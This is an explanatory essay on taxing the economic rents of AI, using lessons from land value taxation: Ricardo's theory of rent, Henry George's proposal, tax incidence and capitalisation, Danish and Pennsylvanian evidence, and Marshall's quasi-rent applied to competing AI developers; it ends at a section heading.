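# Taxing the economic rents of AI: what land value taxation teaches

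## Economic rent and the case for taxing land

Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring an asset or activity into use, whereas rent in everyday speech means any payment for a flat or a field. Land is the standard example. A plot in the middle of a city would be there even if its owner received nothing for it, so everything the bare plot earns is economic rent. Adam Smith thought in 1776 that rent was perhaps the income best suited to a special tax, because taking part of it would not discourage any productive activity.

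Most income from capital is different. Someone who puts 100,000 into a workshop, and could earn 8% elsewhere at similar risk, will build only if she expects at least 8,000 a year. That 8,000 is the normal return, the risk-adjusted return an investor must expect before investing. If she can count on 11,000, the other 3,000 is rent. A tax on the 3,000 leaves the workshop worth building, while a tax that eats into the 8,000 sends her money somewhere else. (Drawing the line is harder after the event, when a lucky success can look like rent.)

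Artificial intelligence has revived interest in rent because modern states rely heavily on taxing wages, and that tax base shrinks if machines take over paid work, as Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). More income would then go to owners of capital, some of it as rent from market power or from things nobody can reproduce. A state that could separate this rent from the normal return on capital could tax it heavily without discouraging investment.

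### Ricardo's three plots

The English economist David Ricardo gave the classic account of where rent comes from in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same outlay of labour and capital. In a new country with more first-grade land than anyone needs, nobody pays to use it. Then the population grows and farmers have to start on the second grade. A farmer can now get 90 quarters from free land or 100 from the best land, so he will pay as much as ten quarters a year for a first-grade plot, and competition with other farmers drives the rent up to the full ten. When the third grade comes into use, the rent of first-grade land rises to twenty quarters and second-grade land rents for ten, for the same reason.

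| Land in use | Rent on No. 1 (yields 100) | Rent on No. 2 (yields 90) | Rent on No. 3 (yields 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 only | 0 | not in use | not in use |
| Nos. 1 and 2 | 10 | 0 | not in use |
| Nos. 1, 2 and 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The owner of the best plot has done nothing between the first row and the last.

Ricardo argued that rent does not raise the price of corn. The price has to cover the cost of growing corn on the worst land in use, and that land pays no rent. High corn prices cause high rents; in his words, "a rent is paid because corn is high". If every landlord waived his rent, bread would cost the same, and the farmers who had been paying rent would keep the money.

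Ricardo therefore concluded that a tax on rent falls wholly on landlords, provided it applies only to rent in the strict sense. A landlord who tried to pass the tax on to a farmer would lose him to the marginal land, which pays neither rent nor tax. But much of what a farmer pays as rent is for barns, drains and fences. A tax on that part would stop landlords building until the price of corn rose enough to restore their profit, so consumers would end up paying the tax. Ricardo added that a tax on every cultivated acre, whatever its rent, would also raise the price of corn, because it would fall on the worst land too.

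Ricardo confined rent to payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", and he excluded payments for Norwegian timber and for coal in the ground. But he recognized that the logic extended beyond soil, writing that air, water and steam pressure would also earn rent if they varied in quality and somebody could own them. Modern definitions don't refer to soil at all. *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* (Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues, 2021), a paper on shifting US taxes onto land, starts from Hal Varian's textbook definition of rent as any payment to a factor of production above the minimum needed to secure its supply.

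### Henry George's proposal

The American writer Henry George turned this theory into a political programme. His *Progress and Poverty* (1879) blamed private ownership of land for the persistence of poverty amid growing wealth. He considered having the state take over all land and let it to the highest bidder, which he thought just but needlessly disruptive. He proposed instead that owners keep their titles and go on buying, selling and bequeathing what they were "pleased to call *their* land". The state would take the rent in taxes, apart from a small percentage left to owners for collecting it, and abolish every other tax.

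Most economists reject that last step because they doubt that a land tax could raise enough money. George believed that land values could pay for all of government in any civilised country, but he was writing when the United States had no federal income tax and governments spent far less. Paul Krugman accepts the logic of taxing land but thinks that it cannot pay for a modern welfare state. Doucet, a declared follower of George, tries to answer Krugman and other sceptics in *Does Georgism Work?*. Doucet gathered estimates of the value of all US land in 2020, which ranged from about $19 trillion to $65 trillion. That range is too wide to say with much confidence what share of public spending a land tax could cover. The case for taxing land does not depend on that share, because replacing even some worse taxes would be an improvement.

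### Why the tax changes no decision

Most taxes make people worse off by more than the revenue they raise. *The Rent Tax Is Too Damn Low* (Jeffers, 2022) gives the example of an apple that sells for $1.00 until the government puts a 50-cent tax on it. A shopper who values the apple at $1.20 no longer buys it, so she loses 20 cents of benefit and the government collects nothing from her. Economists use the term "distortion" for a loss that arises because a tax changes what people produce, buy or invest in.

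A land value tax, a recurrent tax on the value of a site without its buildings, avoids this loss because nothing the owner does with the site changes the bill. For example, a lot might bring in 4,000 a year as a car park, or 16,000 with a building that costs 6,000 a year, including upkeep and a normal return on the construction money. The building would leave the owner 10,000, which is 6,000 more than the car park. With a land tax of 5,000, based on what the site could earn in its best use, the building would leave 5,000 and the car park would lose 1,000, so the gap would still be 6,000. With a 50% tax on the property's revenue instead, either use would leave 2,000 after costs, so the owner would have no reason to build.

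*The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*, the chapter in which George defends his tax, reports that Egyptian peasants cut down their date trees when Mohammed Ali taxed the trees, but that a tax of twice the amount on the land had no such effect.

In Dye and England's *Land Value Taxation* (2009), Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab show that a land tax avoids distorting decisions or affecting the timing of development only if the assessment ignores the site's current use. If the assessor values a car park as a car park, the owner can save tax by keeping it one. Kumhof and colleagues point out that an inaccurate valuation is unfair to the owner but does no economic damage, so long as nothing she does can change it and the tax stays below the site's rent.

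The supply of land for a particular legal use is also less fixed than the supply of land overall. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in its Mirrlees Review of British taxation (2011), reports that in January 2009 a hectare of arable land in south-east England was worth about £20,000, against £2.5 million for a hectare with permission for housing. A land tax takes part of the gain from getting permission, which slightly weakens the incentive to apply. The institute doubted that this would matter much, because landowners would still keep so much of the gain.

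Even a perfectly assessed land tax may change how people save, because it makes landowners poorer. In a 1977 model by Martin Feldstein, which Kumhof and colleagues summarise, savers respond to the tax by moving out of land and into productive capital, and output rises. Guillermo Calvo and co-authors replied in 1979 that the effect disappears if parents care about their children's welfare and leave bequests, provided the government returns the proceeds to households. Unusually for a tax, the dispute is about whether it is neutral or slightly better than neutral.

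### Who pays: the incidence rule

The incidence of a tax describes who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends in the payment. For a tax on something people trade, incidence depends on how readily buyers and sellers change the amount they trade when the price changes. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%, and demand elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity purchased falls in response to the same price rise.

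McGraw Hill's *Elasticity and tax incidence* derives the rule in a few lines. A tax drives a wedge between what buyers pay and what sellers keep, so the tax equals the rise in the buyers' price plus the fall in the sellers' price. Suppose the quantity traded drops by q per cent. Buyers cut back that far only if their price has risen by q divided by the demand elasticity, and sellers only if theirs has fallen by q divided by the supply elasticity. The ratio of the second amount to the total gives:

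seller's share of the tax = demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In EconPort's formula for the buyer's share, the supply elasticity is in the numerator instead. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3, sellers bear a quarter of the tax and buyers three quarters. The rule holds for a small tax in a competitive market. In *Tax Incidence*, Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) also review markets with imperfect competition, where the split also depends on how the firms compete.

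The supply elasticity of land is zero, so the landowner bears the whole tax. Landlords can't pass it on by raising the rent, though people often object that they will. A landlord who could get more from tenants would already be charging it, and the tax gives tenants no new reason to pay more. The economist E. R. A. Seligman, quoted in *The ABC of taxation*, thought the point "so universally accepted as to require no further discussion".

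Unlike a tax on land, a tax on buildings shifts from owners to occupants over time. Owners bear it at first because the buildings are already standing. Over the following years, as George argued, construction stops until rents have risen enough to cover both the usual profit and the tax. An asset's supply can therefore be as fixed as land's for a year and still respond to a tax over a decade.

### Which owner pays: the price formula

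The burden falls on landowners, but land changes hands. Which owners bear it depends on capitalisation, the change in an asset's price when buyers factor a future tax or income into what they will pay.

Let a site yield rent R every year, let r be the interest rate, and let t be an annual tax on the site's price P. A buyer will pay whatever price makes the site as good as other investments, so her rent after tax has to equal the interest she could have earned on the money: R − tP = rP. Rearranged, this is

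P = R / (r + t)

If the interest rate is 5%, a site yielding 10,000 a year sells for 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000. A 5% annual tax on the site's price lowers that price to 10,000 / 0.10 = 100,000 and collects 5,000 a year.

Suppose the government announces the tax on Monday and the owner sells her land on Tuesday. She receives 100,000 for land that was worth 200,000 before the announcement. She bears the entire tax even though she never receives a tax bill, because 5,000 a year for ever, at 5% interest, is worth the 100,000 she lost. Her buyer pays 5,000 in tax each year and keeps 5,000, which is the same 5% return he could have earned elsewhere. Neither he nor any later buyer bears any of the tax unless the tax rate changes again.

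Higher rates bring in more, but by less each time, because the price they apply to keeps falling.

| Annual tax on price | Price of the site | Tax collected a year | Share of the rent taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 66,667 | 6,667 | 67% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| 45% | 20,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

No finite tax rate takes the whole rent, and Kumhof and colleagues would not want one to, because if land had no price, owners would abandon any site whose old building cost more to demolish than it was worth. Their version of the formula also lets rent grow at a steady rate g, which makes the price R / (r + t − g). With growth of 2% a year, the same site sells for about 333,000 untaxed and 125,000 under the 5% tax. The owner loses more than without growth because the tax also takes a share of the rent increases that buyers had already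 paid for.

The formula undercuts one of George's favourite claims, that a land tax would force idle land into use because nobody could afford to hold a site and pay tax on it for nothing. Keeping the example site idle costs its owner 10,000 a year in forgone rent with or without the tax. For a new buyer, that cost is 10,000 of interest on 200,000 before the tax, and 5,000 of interest plus 5,000 of tax afterwards. The tax can still prompt owners to sell or build if they are short of cash or had never thought about what their empty lot was costing them, but this is a weaker claim than George's and depends on how people behave rather than on the theory of rent.

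Capitalisation also causes the main complaint about fairness. The person who loses may have bought the site last month, out of wages and at full price, while the family that sold it to her keeps the gain from decades of rising values. Critics call this confiscation. Kumhof and colleagues reply that almost any change of policy creates losers, and that any compensation should cover only net losses after counting the taxes that the land tax replaces. They also favour introducing the tax gradually, partly to help owners keep up their mortgage payments. Conversely, the Institute for Fiscal Studies warns that simply abolishing Britain's tax on business property would give a windfall to current owners, many of whom paid less for their buildings because of the tax.

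### Five features of a good tax base

The theoretical case for taxing land rests mainly on its fixed supply. Whether a tax office can collect the tax and whether the public will think it fair also depend on other features of land.

1. Its supply is fixed. A tax cannot reduce the amount of land, so owners cannot pass the tax on and nothing useful goes unproduced.
2. It cannot move. This is a separate matter from fixed supply: nobody can make another Vermeer, but the owner of one can ship it to another country before the tax falls due.
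3. Its ownership is visible. Land "cannot be hidden or carried off", as George put it, and a government that knows who owns a site knows whom to bill.
4. An assessor can value it apart from its improvements. This is the weakest of the five. George thought land values easy to ascertain, but in built-up areas few bare plots ever sell, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies calls separate valuation the biggest practical obstacle to the tax. It could not say for certain that the problem is soluble in Britain, but it took encouragement from existing valuation methods and the experience of places such as Denmark, and urged the government to study whether such a tax is feasible.
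5. Other people make most of its value. A site becomes valuable because a city grows around it and taxpayers build the roads and sewers. George relied on this to argue that the community was only taking back what it had created. He applied the same test to other monopolies, and in 1879 it led him to exempt patents and copyrights, whose income he regarded as a reward for the work of inventors and authors.

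## What land value taxes have done in practice

Few governments tax land separately from buildings, and researchers can learn from those that do only when the tax changes in some places but not in similar ones nearby. The best evidence on who ends up paying the tax comes from one reform in Denmark, and most of the evidence on how it affects construction comes from Pennsylvania.

### Who paid in Denmark

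Danish municipalities have had to tax land since 1926. In 2007, when each chose its own annual rate between 1.6% and 3.4% of assessed land value, the government cut the number of municipalities from 270 to 98. Those that merged had to adopt a single rate, capped at a weighted average of the old ones, and nearly all set it at the cap. The tax therefore rose in some towns and fell in their neighbours for reasons that had little to do with local house prices.

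*Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) uses the reform to test whether house prices move by the full present value of a tax change, as the price formula predicts. The working-paper version, *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (2017), divides the merging municipalities into 250 areas. The tax rose by an average of 0.34 percentage points in 139 of them and fell by an average of 0.26 points in 105. In 2003, before the government announced the reform, an average house cost about 1.08 million kroner in both groups. By 2007 it cost 1.635 million where the tax fell and 1.557 million where it rose.

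Høj and colleagues then analysed 211,209 sales of single-family homes between 2001 and 2008. By 2007, an extra annual tax equal to 0.1% of a home's value was associated with a price about 4.3% lower. For a home worth 1.5 million kroner, that is an extra 1,500 kroner a year in tax and about 64,000 kroner off the price. This is full capitalisation if buyers discount future payments at 2.3% a year, because 1,500 is 2.3% of 64,000. Danish government bonds paid about 2.2% after inflation in those years, so the rate looked reasonable. The researchers concluded that whoever owned the land at the time of the announcement had borne the whole tax. Their estimate for 2008 was much smaller, which they attributed to new land assessments and the financial crisis.

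Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024) studied the same reform in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, using prices up to 2019, and got the opposite answer. They compared neighbouring towns that merged and followed individual homes from one sale to the next. They predicted each town's tax change from its 1995 rate, so budget decisions just before the merger could not bias the result. They also used the fact that a land tax is higher, relative to the home's price, for a house on a large plot than for a flat.

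| | Høj and colleagues | Nielsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sale prices from | 2001 to 2008 | 1995 to 2019 |
| Comparison | All areas that merged | Neighbouring towns that merged, same homes over time |
| Adjustment for holiday homes | None | Left out, with a control for their local share |
| Price change for an extra tax of 0.1% of home value | −4.3% | +0.3% (95% interval: −1.3% to +1.8%) |

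Holiday homes seem to explain the disagreement. Areas where the tax fell had more of them, and house prices there were already following a different trend around the time of the reform. When Nielsson and colleagues put holiday homes back into their data and removed the control, they got an implied discount rate of 2.4%, almost the same as in the earlier study. When they excluded holiday homes again, the effect disappeared.

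This is a good reason to doubt the earlier result, but it does not show that capitalisation is zero. The narrow interval in the table depends on combining two kinds of comparison. The comparison that best rules out differences in public services uses only homes within the same town, and its margin of error is wide enough to include full capitalisation at a discount rate of 3.4%, an estimate of the yield on Danish housing.

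Nielsson and colleagues point to rent control as a reason prices might not fall. About half of Danish households rent, nearly all private rents are controlled, and the main types of control let landlords add a tax increase to the rent. Where the law holds rents below what tenants would pay, a higher tax raises the legal ceiling, the tenant pays the difference, and the land is worth as much to its owner as before. The usual argument that landlords can't pass on the tax doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes they already charge as much as they can.

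However, they had no direct data on rents and found no price effect for single-family houses, more than 80% of which are owner-occupied. The cost of renting instead might set the price of these houses too, but they call this speculative. If tenants do pay the tax, it is much less progressive than its supporters expect, because more than 60% of people in each of the bottom five income deciles in Denmark own no property.

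Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. Tubío-Sánchez and Reyes-Bueno (2026), in *Do Land Value Taxes Curb Land Prices?*, examined 1,419 repeat sales of land in Loja, Ecuador. Near the centre, prices fell about 2.5% for each percentage point added to the effective tax rate, and the effect weakened towards the outskirts. With interest at 5%, the price formula gives a fall of about 17% for the first percentage point. The result suggests that buyers only partly account for the tax. The studies of ordinary property taxes that Nielsson and colleagues review range from finding no effect on prices to finding full capitalisation.

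### Feldstein's objection

Comparing towns cannot show who would bear a national land tax, because a national tax might change the economy's total capital. Feldstein (1977) argued in *The Surprising Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent* that landowners could shift part of the tax for this reason.

Because the tax lowers the price of land, people saving for retirement put more of their money into productive capital, such as machinery. More capital per worker raises wages and makes land more productive, which raises its rent. It also lowers the return on capital, and a lower interest rate makes any given rent worth more to a buyer. Land therefore loses less value than the tax alone would suggest.

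The site in the earlier example yields 10,000 a year and sells for 200,000 at 5% interest. A 20% tax on the rent leaves the owner 8,000, and under the simple theory the price falls to 160,000. But if the extra capital raises the rent to 10,200 and lowers the interest rate to 4.5%, the owner keeps 8,160 a year and the site sells for about 181,000. The landowner then loses less than half of what the simple theory predicts. Owners of capital bear part of the tax through lower returns, while workers gain. Feldstein also allowed for cases in which land becomes more expensive than it was before the tax.

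Calvo, Kotlikoff and Rodriguez (1979), in *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent*, replied that bequests remove the effect. Families who leave bequests act as though they lived for ever, and save until the return on capital equals the rate at which they discount the future. A land tax does not change that rate, so in the long run the interest rate returns to its old level and the price of land falls by the full value of the tax. In a second reply, Fane (1984) showed that the classical result holds if the government compensates people for the tax's effect on their wealth. But *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent in an Altruistic Overlapping Generations Economy* argues that the bequest reply can fail even when parents leave bequests.

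The dispute has stayed largely theoretical. A tax change in a few Danish towns cannot move the national interest rate, so the Danish studies would not show Feldstein's effect even if it were large. For someone designing a tax, the objection is mild. The effect makes landowners' losses smaller and harder to predict, but it also increases investment.

### Does a land tax lead to more building?

In theory a land tax leaves the decision to build unchanged, although George hoped it would push idle sites into use. Danish evidence supports the theory. Nielsson and colleagues measured total residential floor space in 2006 and 2015 and found no difference between towns where the tax rose and towns where it fell. They could rule out that a tax one percentage point higher changed floor space by more than about 1% in either direction. Owners of empty plots did not build sooner either.

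Each percentage point of predicted tax increase did, however, lower the share of homeowners aged over 60 by about 6%. Existing owners were no more likely to sell, so older buyers were probably choosing towns with lower taxes.

Some municipalities in Pennsylvania have a split-rate tax, which is a property tax with a higher rate on land than on buildings. Places that adopt one usually raise the rate on land and lower the rate on buildings. Theory predicts more construction after such a change, but only because of the lower tax on buildings.

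Pittsburgh is the best-known case. In 1925 its tax rate on buildings was half its rate on land, and in 1979 and 1980 the city raised the land rate to more than five times the building rate. Oates and Schwab (1997), in *The Impact of Urban Land Taxation*, found that the value of building permits rose by about 70% in the 1980s, far more than in other cities in the region. The local steel industry was collapsing at the time.

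But the city was also short of office space, and Oates and Schwab thought this shortage was the main cause of the boom. They thought the land tax helped by raising money that the city would otherwise have sought from more harmful taxes. Advocates tend to make stronger claims. The Robert Schalkenbach Foundation's *What happened when PA taxed land* credits the split rate with helping stimulate office construction, although it also quotes the economists' more modest conclusion that a land tax "generates revenue but has no damaging side effects on the urban economy".

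Bourassa (1987), in *Land Value Taxation and New Housing Development in Pittsburgh*, tried to separate the effects of the tax rates on land and buildings. He found that the lower tax on buildings led to more new housing, but he found no statistically significant effect of the land rate. The two rates had moved together so closely that he could not have detected a small effect, but the finding agrees with the Danish result.

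Statewide studies also find more construction. The largest estimate, reported by Kumhof and colleagues, is from Tideman and Plassmann (2000), who found that each percentage point of difference between the two rates raised annual construction by 16.8% on average. (Tideman is a co-author of both papers.) Banzhaf and Lavery (2010), in *Can the Land Tax Help Curb Urban Sprawl?*, studied census tracts from 1970 to 2000 and found that the main effect was more homes on the same land. The number of homes grew 4 to 5 percentage points more per decade. Economists had worried that a lower tax on buildings might instead produce larger houses and spread cities out.

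Yang and Hawley (2022), in *Effects of Split-Rate Taxation on Tax Base*, found that the total market value of property rose when a municipality adopted a split rate, and that later changes to the rates had smaller effects.

These studies probably overstate what a whole state or country would gain, because some of the activity moves from neighbouring municipalities. Yang (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Land Value Taxation*, found that split rates slowed job growth in municipalities 5 to 10 miles away, though they raised it 15 to 20 miles away. A study that compares an adopter with its nearest neighbours counts the neighbours' loss as part of the adopter's gain. Some municipalities may also have adopted split rates because they expected to grow. The number of municipalities with split rates peaked in 2000 and has fallen since, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *State-by-State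 Property Tax at a Glance* (2023).

Australia, whose states tax the unimproved value of land every year, has much longer experience but less evidence on the results. According to Kumhof and colleagues, a 1992 study by Kenneth Lusht found faster development where Australian authorities taxed land value. One study from more than thirty years ago adds only a little to the evidence from Pennsylvania.

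### How little the existing taxes raise

Kumhof and colleagues report that Denmark's average land tax rate was 2.7% around 2021 and that the tax brought in just under 3% of the country's tax revenue. The tax was lighter than that rate suggests. A cap on annual increases kept the rate owners actually paid below the official one in a number of municipalities, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Housing Taxation Agreement Stabilises House Prices* (2017). The government also froze land assessments from 2011 while it developed a new valuation system. Denmark switched to new valuations in 2024, with much lower rates to prevent a jump in revenue.

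Estonia taxes land but not buildings, and in recent years the tax has raised only about 0.2% of GDP, less than 1% of the country's tax revenue. Namibia taxes farmland at 0.75%. Even property taxes that cover buildings as well as land averaged only 5.6% of tax revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2018 and 2019.

The United States has no national land tax, but its local property taxes fall partly on land. Kumhof and colleagues estimate that the land portion raised about $251 billion in 2015, or 0.55% of the land's value. This was 1.4% of GDP, roughly the same share as Denmark collected with its separate land tax. Americans once relied on property taxes far more heavily. In 1902 these taxes supplied 42% of all government revenue, though much of that came from buildings.

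### What a large land tax might do

Kumhof and colleagues argue that the United States could collect far more, because they estimate that its land was worth about $45.5 trillion in 2015, or 250% of GDP. They subtracted $43.6 trillion of buildings, equipment and other produced assets from the $89.1 trillion net worth of American households and non-profit organisations. They consider the estimate conservative, partly because the net worth figure leaves out the 400 richest families.

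But the subtraction also counts other non-produced wealth as land, including government bonds and the part of a company's share price that reflects market power. A study by William Larson valued all US land at $23 trillion in 2009, about half as much. Land makes up between 40% and 60% of physical assets in most other rich countries, so the 51% implied by the higher figure is plausible, but this does not confirm the total.

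The paper's main proposal raises the annual tax on land value from 0.55% to 5.55% over 20 years and uses the money to cut other taxes. The paper simulates this in a model of the US economy where households decide how much to work and save, firms combine labour, capital and land, and the government balances its budget every year. The tax rate on income from capital and land falls by about 28 percentage points, and the rate on wages falls by about 10. The table compares this reform with three alternatives.

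| Reform | Long-run output, relative to trend | Gain in welfare, as a share of consumption | Price of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land tax up 5 points, cuts mainly to tax on income from capital and land | +14.8% | +3.4% | −37.9% |
| Land tax up 5 points, cuts spread over income and consumption taxes | +11.1% | +2.8% | −44.7% |
| Wealth tax on land and capital that raises the same revenue | +6.9% | +1.9% | −17.0% |
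| Land tax of 20%, consumption tax of 12.2%, no income taxes | +26.0% | +5.2% | −74.4% |

The growth comes from the tax cuts, since the land tax gives nobody a reason to work or invest more. The results therefore depend heavily on how people respond to lower income taxes. With a less responsive workforce, the output gain in the main proposal falls from 14.8% to 9.9%, and with a more responsive one it rises to 20.8%. If land makes up only 40% of physical assets, the gain is still 13.4%. The gains also arrive slowly, with output up 9.9% after 30 years.

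In a second version of the model, workers, owners of capital and landlords are separate groups. Under the reform, workers gain the equivalent of 8.1% of consumption, owners of capital gain 6.8%, and landlords lose 12.8%. Landlords are only 7.5% of the population in this version, and in reality most people who own land also earn wages or own other assets. Kumhof and colleagues calculate that someone who owns both land and capital would lose income only if land made up at least 86% of those holdings.

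Both versions make two assumptions that the evidence doesn't settle. The first is that land prices adjust freely to the tax, with no rent rules like Denmark's to pass it on to tenants. The second is that households plan as though they lived forever, which rules out Feldstein's effect in the long run. The output figures might hold even if either assumption is wrong, because they come mostly from cutting other taxes, but the estimates of who gains and who loses are less reliable.

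### How firm the findings are

The claim that lower taxes on buildings lead to more building has the broadest support, because several studies of Pennsylvania found this using different data and methods. The size of the effect is much less certain. The evidence that a higher land tax does not discourage construction comes mainly from one Danish reform, but the reform covered most of the country, the data are unusually good, and the result matches the theoretical prediction.

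The evidence for full capitalisation is weaker. The study that appeared to confirm it probably measured a difference between holiday areas and everywhere else. The study that contradicts it has no tested explanation for why buyers ignored the tax. A government should not assume that current owners will bear all of a new land tax, especially where regulations or contracts let them pass it on.

All of this evidence concerns modest taxes. In most Danish towns, the rate changed by less than half a percentage point, a tenth of the increase in the American proposal. Nobody has observed what happens when a modern economy raises a third or more of its revenue from land.

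## How to tell a rent from a return on investment

A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, because nobody had to pay to produce it. Chips, data centres and AI models exist only because investors paid for them, so a high profit from one of these assets may be rent or the return that persuaded investors to fund it. A tax designer can separate the two by asking five questions in order.

1. Would the asset exist if it earned less? If owners would supply just as much of it at a lower return, the difference is rent.
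2. Can rivals make more of it, and how soon? If copying an asset takes five years, its owner can earn high profits for five years, but a lasting tax on those profits will eventually reduce supply.
3. Did investors expect the profit before they spent the money? Rent is the part of the expected profit that exceeds the normal return, after allowing for the chance of failure.
4. Does the profit survive entry by competitors? Profit that disappears when rivals arrive is a poor tax base. Profit that lasts for years while others would like a share of it is probably rent.
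5. Who created the value? This question is about fairness, and the answer does not show whether a tax would discourage investment.

### Marshall's stones

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall imagined a meteor shower that drops a few thousand stones, harder than diamonds, in one place. People pick them all up immediately, and no more can be found. Manufacturers can use the stones to cut any material, so the owners earn a large income. A tax on the stones falls wholly on their owners, as a land tax falls on landowners, because it cannot change the number of stones.

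Marshall then changed the supply. If the stones lie scattered over public ground, people will hunt for them until the likely gain only just covers the labour and capital required. If the stones are brittle and anyone can quickly get more at a steady cost, a stone earns little more than interest on that cost. A tax then falls almost at once on the people who use the stones.

Most business assets fall in between, because they last for years and take time to replace. When demand for such an asset jumps, its owners can earn far more than a normal return until new supply arrives. Marshall called this income a quasi-rent. He used the example of a tax on printing presses, which at first takes part of the earnings of existing presses and leaves the price of printing unchanged. As the old presses wear out, printers buy new ones only if the price of printing has risen enough to cover the tax. They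 also run each press for longer hours, since the tax is the same however much a press prints.

The difference between rent and interest mostly "turns on the length of the period which we have in view", as Marshall wrote in *On Rent* (1893). A one-year tax on an asset that takes three years to build will fall mainly on existing owners. But if investors expect the government to repeat the tax, they will build less.

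A surprise gain on something already built is a partial exception. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that the government can tax such a windfall without distortion, because the owners invested without expecting it. They add that this works only if the government can tell old capital from new, because investors would stop building new capital if it were taxed too.

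### Scarcity, monopoly and quasi-rent

Suppose one person owns all of Marshall's unbreakable stones. If she uses every stone as much as is profitable, her income is high only because there are so few stones, and it is called scarcity rent. If she locks half of them in a vault to raise the price of using the rest, the extra income is monopoly rent. A tax on her profit takes part of either rent without changing her plans, because the plan that earns the most before a 50% tax also earns the most after it. The tax therefore gives her no reason to take the stones out of the vault.

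| | Why the income is high | What rivals can do | Effect of a lasting tax on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity rent | Nobody can make more of the asset | Only buy it from its owner | The owner pays and supply stays the same |
| Monopoly rent | The owner restricts output or keeps rivals out | Bring the price down, if they can get in | The owner pays and the price stays too high |
| Quasi-rent | Investors needed it to cover earlier costs and risks | Build more, given time | Investors build less in future |

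A government can tax monopoly rent or use competition to remove it, but it cannot tax rent that competition has removed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which examines how Britain could tax an automated economy, notes that more competition among leading AI developers would shrink their rent and leave nothing to tax.

Korinek and Stiglitz see an advantage in taxing the rent, because a government can direct the revenue to workers who lose from automation, whereas the lower prices that competition brings mostly help people with money to spend. But in the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), all workers do better under competition, though only if the government redistributes the gains. Output rises by enough to compensate those whom AI replaces and still leave the others better off. The model leaves open whether the prospect of monopoly profits speeds up AI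 development, which could reverse this result.

The same model suggests that early in the AI transition, rents are small relative to the cost of compensating the workers who lose from it. A profit tax would not raise enough at that stage, so the government would also have to tax workers whose skills complement AI.

### Five developers, one success

Luck can also make a normal return look like rent. Suppose five AI developers each invest 10 billion in a different approach. Everyone knows exactly one will work, but nobody knows which. After one year, the successful developer will receive 60 billion and the other four nothing. Investors require a 10% return, so each developer has to offer expected receipts of at least 11 billion. A one-in-five chance of 60 billion is worth 12 billion, so all five go ahead.

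A year later, the winner reports a profit of 50 billion on an investment of 10 billion. Only 5 billion of that profit is true rent, though nearly all of it looks like rent. The group invested 50 billion, needed 55 billion back to invest at all, and got 60 billion. The other 45 billion of the winner's profit is quasi-rent, which covers the 40 billion that the other four lost and a normal return of 5 billion on everything the group invested.

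Suppose the government had announced a 50% tax on the winner's profit, with no relief for the losers. The tax would take 25 billion and leave the winner with 35 billion. Expected receipts would fall to 7 billion per developer, below the required 11 billion. Nobody would invest, so the tax would collect nothing. The highest rate investors would accept is 10%, which would take exactly the 5 billion of rent. A tax that gave relief for losses could have a much higher rate.

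The answer depends heavily on the odds of winning. In every row of the table below, a developer invests 10 billion and the winner reports a 50 billion profit.

| Developers who must try for one to succeed | Total invested (billion) | Receipts needed (billion) | True rent (billion) | Highest workable tax on the winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 49 | 98% |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 38 | 76% |
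| 5 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 10% |

A tax authority therefore cannot tell from the winner's accounts how much of its profit is rent. It would also need to know how many other companies failed, how much they lost, and what odds investors saw at the time. Some of the failed companies will have closed, and nobody recorded the odds. Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish rent that investors expected in advance from quasi-rent that repays them for earlier investment, and they warn that a high return may simply compensate for risk.

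The tax does less damage if the developers are racing towards the same goal and one of them is sure to reach it, however many take part. With 35 billion left for the winner after tax, two developers would drop out and the other three would each expect 11.7 billion, which is enough for them to carry on. Society loses if the two that dropped out would have improved the product or delivered it sooner, but gains if they would only have duplicated the work. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that some of an innovator's profit may be money that would otherwise have gone to a rival, so the private reward for winning can exceed the benefit to society.

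### Innovator rents and the entry test

Korinek and Stiglitz define innovator rents as payoffs above the cost of innovating, and argue that these rents depend on who else could have tried to innovate. If many equally capable people can enter, they keep entering until the expected rent falls to zero, though a few may still end up with billions while most get almost nothing. The five developers are close to this case.

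Rents persist when entry is restricted, perhaps because only a few people have the necessary skills. The threat of price competition can also keep rivals out. If a newcomer knows that the established company would respond by cutting its price to the cost of supplying one more customer, she cannot expect to recover the money she would spend developing her own product. So she stays out, and the established company never has to cut its price.

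When many companies in a field have failed, a successful one's high profits may amount to little more than the going rate of return for the risk its investors took. High profits that last for many years while hardly anyone tries to enter the field are better evidence of rent. Even an open field can contain some rent, because people who know they are better than their rivals can expect more than a normal return.

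Korinek and Stiglitz are nonetheless optimistic about taxing the winners of winner-takes-all contests. They see "little reason to believe" that Bill Gates would have invented or invested much less if someone had told him at the start that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. This is their judgement, and they do not estimate the effect.

It is plausible for a founder who needed little outside money and would have been happy with far less, but less so for a company that has to raise billions from investors who allow for the chance of failure. In the five-developer example, a 50% tax on the winner's profit above 10 billion would still take 20 billion. Each developer could then expect to receive 8 billion, so nobody would invest. The threshold would have to be 40 billion. A threshold protects investment only if it is high enough to cover the cost of the failures, which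 differs between industries.

### Who created the value

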